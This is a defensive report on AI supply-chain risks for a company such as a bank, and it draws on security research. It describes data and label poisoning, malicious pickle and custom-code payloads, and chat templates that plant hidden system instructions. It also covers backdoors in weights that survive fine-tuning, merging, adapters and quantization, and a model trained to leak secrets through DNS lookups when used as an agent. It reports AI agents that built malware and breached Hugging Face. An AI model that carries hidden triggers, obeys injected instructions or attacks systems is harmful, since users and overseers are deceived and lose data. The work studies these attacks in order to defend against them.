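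The researchers replaced the library function that generates the noise with one that returns noise chosen by the attacker, a change that a malicious package could make in practice. When the user typed a prompt that the attacker had prepared for, three versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator reproduced the attacker's picture exactly. The weights were still bit-for-bit identical to the official release, so a checksum of them would not have detected the attack. These were downloaded models, but a company that trained its own image generator would probably use the same sort of library to generate noise.

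The attack is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. If the attacker doesn't know the prompt, the picture becomes only somewhat more like the target. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was between 0.22 and 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for ordinary random noise. The paper also goes too far in calling the attack inherently undetectable. Tests of the weights would miss it, but a company could detect the simplest version by calling the noise function twice and checking whether it returns the same numbers. As a defence, the researchers take the noise from a quantum device. Most of the benefit probably comes from bypassing the tampered function, which any trusted source of random numbers could do.

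MITRE rates attacks through hardware only as feasible so far, but hardly any company makes its own processors, and a company that rents servers trusts their operator with its data and finished weights. Smith and Ingram also point to compression, in which developers shrink a finished model to run on a car's computer or another small device. Compression changes the weights after training, and often after the company has done most of its testing.

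### Labellers and data contractors

Collecting and labelling enough data is too expensive for most organisations, as Smith and Ingram note, so many rely on public or commercial datasets. A labeller decides which answer the model should learn. If a contractor labelling payments for a bank marked the fraudulent ones at one shop as genuine, the bank's fraud detector would learn to let them through. Researchers call this label flipping, and Smith and Ingram cite work that planted a trigger by changing only the labels. Checking a random sample of labels might help, but if the contractor flipped only a few in every thousand, the bank could easily miss them or take them for honest mistakes.

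Developers of language models also hire contractors to write example answers and to choose the better of two answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested what a dishonest contributor could do at this stage. The training set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or about 90 examples, was enough for the attack to succeed on over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, while the model still refused almost all harmful requests without it. One person could easily write 90 examples. Souly and colleagues likewise found that, in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples matters most, and that increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

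In the 2026 experiment, a later round of training on clean preferences between answers deactivated the backdoor. A company could therefore use different contractors for different stages, but this isn't a reliable defence, because the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived the same kind of training almost unchanged. All these results come from laboratories. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers know less about how practical this would be.

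A contractor can also leak what the company gives it. To have transactions labelled, the bank would have to hand over customers' records and instructions explaining what it considers suspicious. A fraudster could learn from those instructions how to avoid detection, and the bank's own security wouldn't stop somebody from stealing them from the contractor. NCSC New Zealand warns that large collections of training data are attractive targets, and cites a survey in which most organisations had suffered AI-related data leaks. The survey covers leaks of every kind, so it doesn't show how often contractors are to blame.

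### Small models trained on the company's own records

The best defense of in-house training is that most of the alarming research concerns language models, which few companies train from scratch. Far fewer people supply what goes into a fraud detector than into a language model.

| What the model needs | Fraud detector trained on the bank's records | Language model trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
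| Examples | The bank's customers and the shops they use | Anyone who can post on a page that a crawler visits |
| Labels or sample answers | The bank's analysts, and customers who report fraud | Contractors, often many of them |
| Software | Maintainers of the training library and the packages it needs | The same, usually with more packages |

This reply is largely correct about data. Posting comments on 190,000 websites would not affect the bank's detector. We also can't infer from the experiments with 250 documents how many false transactions it would take to mislead such a detector, because nobody in that study trained a model on transaction records.

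A company's own records are usually records of what other people did. Fraudsters among a bank's customers, for example, could make months of honest purchases through a shop they control, so that the next version of the bank's fraud detector learns to classify the shop's transactions as legitimate. This would be poisoning, and the bank needs a defence against it, but it would not be a supply-chain attack in any useful sense, since the fraudsters aren't suppliers and haven't compromised one.

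The reply is much weaker for software. A small model may need fewer packages than a large one, but one compromised package is enough to steal the bank's keys. A small team might also be less likely to check updates before installing them.

### Answers to the three questions

The parties upstream who could change the fraud detector are mainly the maintainers of the training software, anyone who takes over their releases, the operator of any rented servers, and any firm that sells data or labels to the bank. For a language model trained on web text, they also include a large part of the public.

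Poisoned training examples affect the weights and therefore every copy of the model, and Graf and colleagues warn that repairing it may require retraining from scratch. Malicious software in the account a bank uses for training could access years of customers' transactions.

A company that trains its own model has an advantage in noticing tampering before it does harm, because it holds the data, code and weights and can examine all of them. Ordinary accuracy tests are not enough. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests before their later training, against 58.3% for the clean model. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, since the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. To benefit from this, a company has to keep the exact data it trained on and search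 it without knowing the trigger.

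## Derived models: code and instructions that arrive with the download

The bank's support assistant began as a folder of files that its programmers downloaded from a model hub. Before they could fine-tune the model, they had to load it, which means running a program that reads the files and sets up the model in memory. Some of the files can contain code, and some ways of loading them run that code. If a programmer loads the files that way, a stranger's code runs with all the access of the programmer's account.

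A download can also contain written instructions that the model receives along with every customer's question. These instructions can change what the model writes, or what it does if the bank lets it use tools, but they don't run any code themselves.

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving data to a file so that another program can restore it later. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a page in the hub's documentation, describes it as the default format for PyTorch weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and a program loads the file by following them:

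1. The loader reads the instructions in order.
2. Some of them place numbers or text in memory.
3. Others name a Python function and have the loader call it on those values. An honest file uses this to arrange weights into a table of the right shape.
4. The loader calls whatever function the file names, and continues.

An attacker only has to name a different function, such as one that starts another program. The file can still contain working weights, so the user may get the model they expected.

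Attackers have used this method on Hugging Face. The security company Rapid7 found pickle-based model files there that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer. heise's *Hugging Face* reports on two more such models, which researchers at ReversingLabs named "nullifAI". Both models opened a connection that let the attacker send commands to the victim's machine.

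PyTorch has blocked most of this since version 2.6, which by default does not call arbitrary functions while loading weights. Companies are still exposed if they use older versions, turn the restriction off, or load pickle files with other libraries.

### Custom code

Many programmers load models with Transformers, a Hugging Face library that already contains the architecture code for well-known models. For a new architecture, the publisher can put Python files next to the weights and add a line to the configuration that directs Transformers to them. Transformers ignores these files unless the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. The publisher's code then runs during loading, so an attacker needs no bug or trick to run code. PyTorch has a similar setting, trust_repo. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues,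 2026) treats both settings as a security concern for model hubs generally, including ModelScope and OpenCSG.

Companies that followed the official advice to leave trust_remote_code off have sometimes still been vulnerable. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Pluto Security disclosed in June. An attacker could put a payload in a model's configuration file, and an ordinary loading command would run it even with the setting off. Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026), published in July, reports three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators.

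Some attackers ask the user to run a program. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository (a publisher's folder on the hub) that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The company's report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), explains that one of the repository's files fetched a password stealer for Windows. The repository showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. That number may be inflated, since Claw Times reports that most of the 667 accounts that liked it appeared to be automated.

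### Chat templates

Developers write chat templates in Jinja, a small language for filling in text, with conditions and loops. Attackers can abuse a template in two ways.

A malicious chat template can break out of Jinja, the template language, and run code on the machine. Transformers prevents this by processing templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but some servers use Jinja without one. A malicious template can also add the attacker's text to the conversation. The added text doesn't appear in the chat window, and the model may treat it as an instruction from its developer. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because adding text is a normal function of templates.

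*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) credits Pillar Security with demonstrating this in July 2025 and cites later laboratory tests by Fogel and colleagues on 18 models. The harm depends on what the company has connected to the model. The bank's assistant might give customers a fraudulent telephone number. A coding agent with permission to run commands could install malware.

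### What safetensors and GGUF prevent

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format as a safer replacement for pickle. A safetensors file has a short header listing the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), followed by the weights. It contains no instructions for a loader to follow, so opening it doesn't run code. The loader also rejects any file in which the listed tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header, so no other data can be hidden there.

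GGUF is popular with people who run models on their own machines with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. It puts everything in one file, with the chat template near the beginning and the weights at the end. It doesn't use pickle either, but the programs that read it ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can append a whole program there and the model will still work normally.

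| Part of the download | What an attacker could do | What helps | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Run code on loading | PyTorch 2.6 or later, with its default setting | Attacks on older versions and on programs that lift the restriction |
| Safetensors weights | Plant a backdoor in the numbers | Nothing in the format | The backdoor |
| GGUF file | Plant a backdoor, poison the template or append a program | The software that runs the model never runs the appended program | The backdoor and the template; the appended program, if something else extracts it |
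| Custom Python files | Run code on loading | Leaving trust_remote_code off | Attacks that use flaws like those of June and July 2026 |
| Separate chat template | Run code or add instructions | A sandbox, against code | The added instructions |

Accepting only safetensors keeps code out of the weights file, but it doesn't protect a company from the other files in the folder. The June 2026 flaw, for instance, was in how Transformers read the configuration.

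### Four campaigns in autumn 2026

Pluto Security reported in October that it had found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts on Hugging Face. Most of the details below come from Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight language model, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. Victims who had trust_remote_code on got a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The most popular repository didn't contain a model. After Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts, the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories.

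The most popular repository was downloaded 28,412 times, but nobody knows how many servers it infected. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts a case that the software security company JFrog reported on 24 November. An AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had published a fake Llama model that used all three methods above, with custom Python files, malicious pickles and a template that attempted to escape Jinja. The code stole passwords and keys and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that lets its servers exchange data with the hub might not find that traffic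 suspicious.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account posted a fake Mistral model with no weights, which Hugging Face's scanners did not flag. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, although nine held malformed test files and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

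Two days later, on 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün reports that the scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day.

Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which had appended a Windows trojan to each file. Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. From then on, both models began each answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan if the user ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template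 added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

The "2400+ victims" in the headline of Düzgün's report are downloads, which the text concedes aren't people. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German check of the findings by KIberblick, points out that loading the files doesn't infect anyone. For that to happen, a user had to run the printed command, or an agent with sufficient permissions had to follow the hidden instruction. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found an identical copy of one file, downloaded 173 times, still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

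All five models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had altered them to stop them refusing requests. A bank is unlikely to use such a model to talk to its customers, but a programmer might try one on a work laptop. Pluto's counterfeits are more worrying because it is normal for a company to download a small test version of a well-known model.

### How few attacks and many flagged files can both be true

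Malspark found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. That rate covers only the poisoned templates and hidden bytes it was looking for, not malicious models in general. Everything it found was in GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held such files, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000. The scan also covered a single day, so it couldn't count the fake Privacy Filter, which Hugging Face had removed in May, or the ARTEX repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days before the scan.

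*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, an Adelaide University study from October 2026, gives a much larger number. Nguyen, Le and Babar searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Insights DB, a public database of scan results, had flagged as of January. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 references across 5,040 repositories. Other developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 derivatives, and 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face referred to at least one flagged model.

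These findings are compatible with Malspark's because a flagged file is unsafe to load but not necessarily malicious. In the part of the sample that the researchers examined closely, most flags concerned formats, such as pickle, that can run code when loaded. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. In one typical entry, Palo Alto Networks, the security company that now publishes the database, labels a small fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model "suspicious" because it would run code when loaded.

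Some of the flagged models are almost certainly harmless. The one with the most references, 976 in 350 code repositories, is a file that Hugging Face made for testing software. The one with the most derivatives, 100 of the 419, is YOLO11 from Ultralytics, a well-known maker of image-recognition models. Others may well be malicious. Nguyen and colleagues say the scanner's verdict on a popular sentiment classifier, which 449 code repositories mention, is confirmed. They measured how widely developers use flagged models and didn't count infections.

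The study's more important result for a company is about how programmers load models. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, excluding test code. None of the patterns included a check of the model file's fingerprint or origin. Any conditions in the code dealt with practical matters, such as whether the model was already on the disk. In 48 places the programmer had turned on trust_remote_code.

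Nguyen and colleagues also counted 533 places where a program would load a flagged pickle file unsafely. That count is probably somewhat too high for up-to-date systems, because it includes calls to PyTorch's loading function that didn't specify the safe setting, which has been the default since version 2.6. The loading patterns also come from open-source projects, and a company might check a model before its programs can reach it.

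Even when a flagged file turns out to be harmless, a company is still exposed as long as its programs load new versions unsafely, because attackers can compromise an honest publisher and tamper with the next version. Attackers have already compromised Ultralytics and put cryptocurrency-mining malware into its software library.

### How a trusted name can change hands

Programs usually ask a hub for a model by name, which consists of the publisher's account followed by the model's title. In 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could exploit this, and called the problem model namespace reuse:

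1. A publisher deletes its account, or transfers a model to another account.
2. The old account name becomes available, and an attacker registers it.
3. The attacker creates a model with the old title, so that the full name is the same as before.
4. Programs that still use the old name download the attacker's files.

The company's own code doesn't change, and neither does the model's entry in any approved list that records only names. Even a company that examined the original model thoroughly could still be exposed. Cloud providers' catalogues can have the same problem if they fetch models by name. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that it remained a threat to anyone who relies on the name alone.

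A program can avoid this by requesting one exact version, using an identifier that the replacement would not share. Hugging Face recommends this, but Nguyen and colleagues note that nothing enforces it. Requesting an exact version also protects against a publisher who changes the files but keeps the name. A company that had locked its copy of a Mir2k model to the version available on 24 November would have kept a file with a trojan at the end but never received the template that triggered it.

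Mir2k also tried to claim the names of expected models before their release. KIberblick reports that the account had created twelve empty repositories with names such as "Qwen4-27B". Anyone who searched for the name alone on release day might have found Mir2k's version first.

### The hub as a supplier

A company that downloads from Hugging Face depends on the hub as well as the publisher, because the hub stores the files and controls which ones it sends. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the hub's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began when its servers processed a malicious dataset, which exploited a loader that ran code from outside and a configuration file that allowed template injection. The same two kinds of weakness endanger people who download models. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved through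 several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had verified that its software packages and container images were clean, but for public models, datasets and applications it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. With millions of repositories to check, perhaps no company could honestly have said more. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the same findings but relied on the company's account. Hugging Face did not disclose whether the stolen credentials would have allowed the intruder to alter public models.

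The intruder was an autonomous AI agent. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, a later account, traces it to OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. If so, the intruder was probably not trying to infect the hub's users, and we can't conclude much about what a criminal with the same access would have done.

Control of a hub can also change without an attack. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. A company that downloads models from Hugging Face therefore has a different supplier, without having chosen one.

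### What file scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face uses several scanners. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, ClamAV, an ordinary virus scanner, runs whenever someone changes a repository. The hub also lists the functions that each pickle file would call, so users can spot any that don't belong in a model. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI describes a further check for known exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. JFrog's scanner examines any code it finds and tries to determine whether it is harmful, which should reduce false alarms.

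These checks work best against malware that somebody has seen before and against dangerous functions in pickle files. They missed a good deal in autumn 2026:

- **Ordinary Python code.** The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog didn't detect the miners in Pluto's fake Qwen2 models. Code that downloads and starts another program may be malware or an installer, and a scanner can't easily tell which.
- **Large files.** KIberblick cites documentation that limits the hub's virus scan to files under 2 GB. Even at half a byte per weight, a model with nine billion weights takes up 4.5 GB, so the larger Mir2k model was probably too big.
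- **Compressed programs.** Mir2k compressed the trojan in its second file, which removed the byte patterns that scanners search for.
- **Instructions in plain language.** A poisoned template contains no malware. It contains a sentence asking the model to do something, and neither virus scanners nor pickle scanners raised an alert about the five models that Malspark found.

A scanner also can't examine what isn't in the download. The timdedid models contained only an instruction to fetch a script, and the attacker could have replaced that script at any time.

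Attackers can adapt to pickle scanning too. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Liu and others on pickle files that evade current scanners. A warning is therefore a good reason not to load a file, but a clean scan is weak evidence that the file is safe.

### The three questions for a downloaded model

The publisher of the bank's open-weight model could change what the bank downloads, and so could anyone who takes over the publisher's account or abandoned name, or who breaks into the hub. Volunteers make many of the GGUF versions of well-known models, and if the bank downloads one of these, it depends on whoever did the conversion as well as on the original developer.

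Malicious code in the download could access the past customer conversations that the bank uses for fine-tuning, and probably keys to other systems. The code in ARTEX's second model searched for the settings of databases and model servers, so its author was apparently targeting more than one machine. A poisoned template would affect every conversation, and it would remain in the finished assistant if the bank fine-tuned the weights but kept the template. Unsafe formats also persist. Of 24 models that other developers fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier, only four had moved to safetensors.

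The bank has a reasonable chance of noticing this kind of tampering before it does harm, because it can inspect the files before loading them, and a configuration file and a chat template take only a few minutes to read. Comparing the template with the original developer's version would have revealed the added instructions in all five of Malspark's models, at least after 26 November. Nobody can find a backdoor in the weights by reading them, because they are billions of numbers.

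## Derived models: behaviour inherited in the weights

A downloaded model can misbehave even if its folder contains no harmful code and its chat template is clean. The original developer, or anyone who altered the model later, may have put a backdoor in the weights, and the bank's support assistant could have inherited it.

### How ordinary weights can hold a backdoor

The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which first describes two networks running in parallel. One classifies images, and the other only looks for the trigger. A final step outputs the classifier's answer unless the other network has found the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's answer. A customer would notice the extra network, but the classifier has enough weights to do both jobs, and training on poisoned images can find suitable values for them.

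In an experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was a small bright mark in the corner of the image. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of normal images, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. When the mark was present, the backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99% of the time.

A small calculation shows why an accuracy test can't reveal this. Suppose a road-sign classifier is right on 98% of normal photos and wrong on every photo that has a yellow sticker on the sign. If q is the share of test photos with a sticker, the test will measure

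accuracy = 0.98 × (1 − q)

A normal test set has no photos with the sticker, so q is 0 and the classifier scores 98%, the same as a clean one. If 10 of 10,000 photos happened to include the sticker, the score would fall only to 97.9%, which is within the variation expected from choosing a different 10,000 photos.

### Fine-tuning

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a derived model inherits a backdoor. They took a backdoored classifier for American road signs and retrained its last layers on clean photos of Swedish signs. The new classifier correctly identified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, slightly more than the 72.7% for one built from an American model without a backdoor. With the trigger present, the new classifier's accuracy fell to 61.6%, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form.

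Recent experiments on language models show a similar partial loss. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into three Qwen programming models. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the model would issue a command that sent a file of passwords to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting company might, first by fine-tuning on clean examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Before this further training, the ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs. The researchers also made a version of the backdoor strengthened to survive the further training.

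| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did most of the damage to the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. To see why some backdoors last longer, let B(θ) be the model's error on the hidden behaviour, which is low when the backdoor works well, and C(θ) its error on the company's own task. A training step of size η moves the weights in the direction that reduces C fastest. Its effect on the backdoor is roughly

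B(θ − η∇C) ≈ B(θ) − η ∇B·∇C

A strong backdoor starts with a low B, so it can lose some strength and still work. The last term depends on whether the two tasks change the weights in similar directions. If they do, ∇B·∇C is positive and the company's own training reinforces the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues adjusted their model before release to lower B and increase ∇B·∇C. They used different training examples from the company's but drew them from the same collection of software tasks, which may have made the attack easier than it would be in practice.

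The largest model is also a less convincing threat than the table suggests. Its clean version solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard programming test, while the backdoored versions solved 5% to 7%, so a company that ran the test would probably have rejected them. The test would not have exposed tampering with the 7-billion-parameter model, but only because even its clean version solved none of the problems.

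A backdoor that rarely works after further training can still be a threat if an attacker can try many times. In one test, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked on only 2 of 100 triggered inputs after all the training. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Other recent papers found that backdoors can survive clean training. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as its trigger, so no suspicious word needs to appear. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one derived from a clean model (91.55% against 91.68%). *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that methods for stopping a model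 from forgetting earlier skills can also help preserve a backdoor.

### Merging

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. If θ₀ is the weights of the base model and θ₁ is the weights of a fine-tuned version, then τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ is what fine-tuning changed. The simplest merge is θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …), where λ scales the changes. A bank could merge a model fine-tuned for customer service with one fine-tuned for Spanish.

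*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether backdoors in Llama-3-8B survived merging with two clean models. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0% under all four merging methods tested. But a backdoor the researchers designed to survive merging, partly by amplifying its share of the change in weights, kept a success rate of about 92% to 100%.

A later attack uses a backdoor that works only after the model is merged. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, trained a model to refuse harmful requests, with or without the trigger, but placed its weights very close to the point at which the trigger would make it comply. Almost any merge then pushes the weights past that point. The attacker doesn't need to know which other models will be merged, because the training simulates many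 possible merges. The model complied with none of the harmful test requests before merging, but afterwards it complied with 86% to 96% of those that contained the trigger, across versions built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 or 9 billion weights.

Chen and colleagues also tested a detector meant to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. It scored 50% to 57% on the models before merging and 94% to 100% afterwards. A company that merges models therefore has to test the result, even if a hub or an auditor has already checked each source model. The detector also needs an input that contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model than for approving one.

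### Adapters

An adapter is small and takes little compute to train, but it can carry a complete backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained one that turns a small Qwen model into a security filter, which labels incoming prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The training data contained 25 poisoned examples and 546 clean ones. The filter labelled 95.7% of the test prompts correctly, the same accuracy as a filter trained without the poisoned examples. When a malicious prompt began with a reference to a certain internet standard, the filter labelled it harmless every time.

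References to other standards in the same series also worked as triggers, in 96% of tests, but similar-looking references to other organisations' standards worked in only 17%. A tester who suspected that the trigger was some kind of technical citation and tried a few could easily pick the wrong kind.

Users often combine adapters, which doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) tested an image generator with four adapters in use at once, and found that one backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% and another's from 81.4% to 65.5%. For language models, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated an earlier attack that merges a malicious adapter into a useful one. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights refused 98% to 99% of harmful test requests before the attack and 9% to 10% after it. The same test on a Llama model was uninformative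 because that model refused almost nothing even before the attack.

### Compression

Most companies that run a model themselves will want to shrink it, usually by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values (256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits). *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) found that hidden behaviour in image classifiers can survive this rounding. The backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time at 8 bits and more than 90% at 4 bits. Five standard defences had a combined detection rate of only 20% on the original models and detected nothing at 8 bits.

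As with merging, an attacker can plant a backdoor that activates when the model is compressed. Anyone who knows the rounding method can calculate how much it will shift each weight, so an attacker can choose weights that make the model behave well before rounding and badly after it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) credits Egashira and others with first demonstrating this in models that generate text, and extends the attack to translation-style models that handle several languages. Testing the original file would not be enough, because the company never runs that version.

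Another way to shrink a model is pruning, which removes some of its weights. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning could remove backdoors in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored language models for testing defences. Removing half of certain components cut the success rate of a backdoor that disables refusals from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by roughly a quarter. A backdoor that made answers negative in tone got stronger under the heaviest pruning, even though the models by then scored no better than chance on that test.

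### A model that steals a secret when it has tools

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, published in October 2026, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) present a backdoor that does not need anyone to supply a trigger. Both are researchers at JFrog, the company that reported the ARTEX models. They fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 8 billion weights to react to being used as an agent. If the model's input shows that it can run commands on a computer, its first response includes a command that reads a secret from the agent's settings and sends it out inside internet address lookups, as in the torchtriton attack. The model then answers the user's question as usual and doesn't mention the command.

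The attack works only if the agent software runs the model's first command without asking a person, a secret is within its reach, and address lookups can reach the public internet. The researchers consider these common defaults. In their tests, the attack succeeded with five of the six command formats they tried, from inside a sandbox whose firewall blocked all outgoing traffic except address lookups. Instructing the model not to run anything did not prevent the attack in any of the 20 trials.

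A company that tried the model as an ordinary chatbot would have noticed nothing, because the model behaved normally when it could not run commands. It also did its job no worse than the unaltered model, passing 12 of 12 small tasks compared with 11.

File scanners would not have helped, because they look for code that runs when a program loads the model, and this download contained only numbers. The harmful command didn't exist until the model wrote it, and the company's own agent software would then have run it.

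The attack has weaknesses. It failed when the sandbox could look up only approved addresses, and it would have found nothing to steal if the company had kept secrets out of the agent's settings. The model also wrote the same command every time, which would make the attack easy to recognise once somebody had reported it. The researchers tested one model, in a laboratory, with a fake secret. They showed that such an attack is feasible and needs little computing (the training took about three hours on one Apple computer), but not that anybody has used one.

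### The lack of known victims

As of early December 2026, no company is publicly confirmed to have been harmed by backdoored weights, which is a serious objection to worrying much about them. The malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face in autumn 2026 all relied on code or chat templates. MITRE grades supply-chain attacks through models as "realized", but its category includes models that come with malicious code. Criminals also have good reasons to prefer code, because it works as soon as the victim loads the file, whereas a backdoor usually works only if it survives the victim's changes and somebody then supplies the trigger.

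The usual reply is that a company would struggle to recognise such a case. If a trigger made the bank's fraud detector wrongly approve a payment, the bank would see one more mistake by a model it already knew was imperfect. Even a company that investigated might not know whether anyone had planted the fault. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, found that models often develop similar weaknesses by accident. For instance, a model might learn to rely on grass to identify cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a deliberate trigger.

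This reply shows that the lack of public reports is weak evidence against such attacks, but it doesn't show that any have happened. How weak depends on how often a case would become public. If, purely as a guess, the public would hear of one case in ten, the chance of hearing nothing would be 90% after a single case and about 12% (0.9²⁰) after 20. On that guess, the lack of reports is only weak evidence against a few cases, but stronger evidence against dozens.

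The reply is also weaker for some attacks than for others. A wrong answer can pass as a mistake, but an agent that sends out passwords leaves a record of the command it ran, and people tend to notice when someone uses stolen keys. If attacks like *Model-as-a-Trojan* were already common, some company would probably have noticed.

### How well detection works

Published detectors can score well, but most depend on the defender knowing something that a real company might not. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean ones for comparison, but does much worse on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that causes it. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though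 it needed much more computing. They consider traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search, and say that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty.

Hughes and colleagues tested a simple search for the trigger on their backdoored models. They tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on about 150 prompts each, and ranked these candidates by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three methods that are more sophisticated, and use the model's gradients to construct an input, never found the trigger.

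A company couldn't expect to do as well, because the researchers had included the trigger in the list of tokens and knew which behaviour to look for. If the trigger were a sequence of three tokens, a list of 24,000 would give nearly 14 trillion combinations. Some of the trigger's first-place rankings were also meaningless. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour too.

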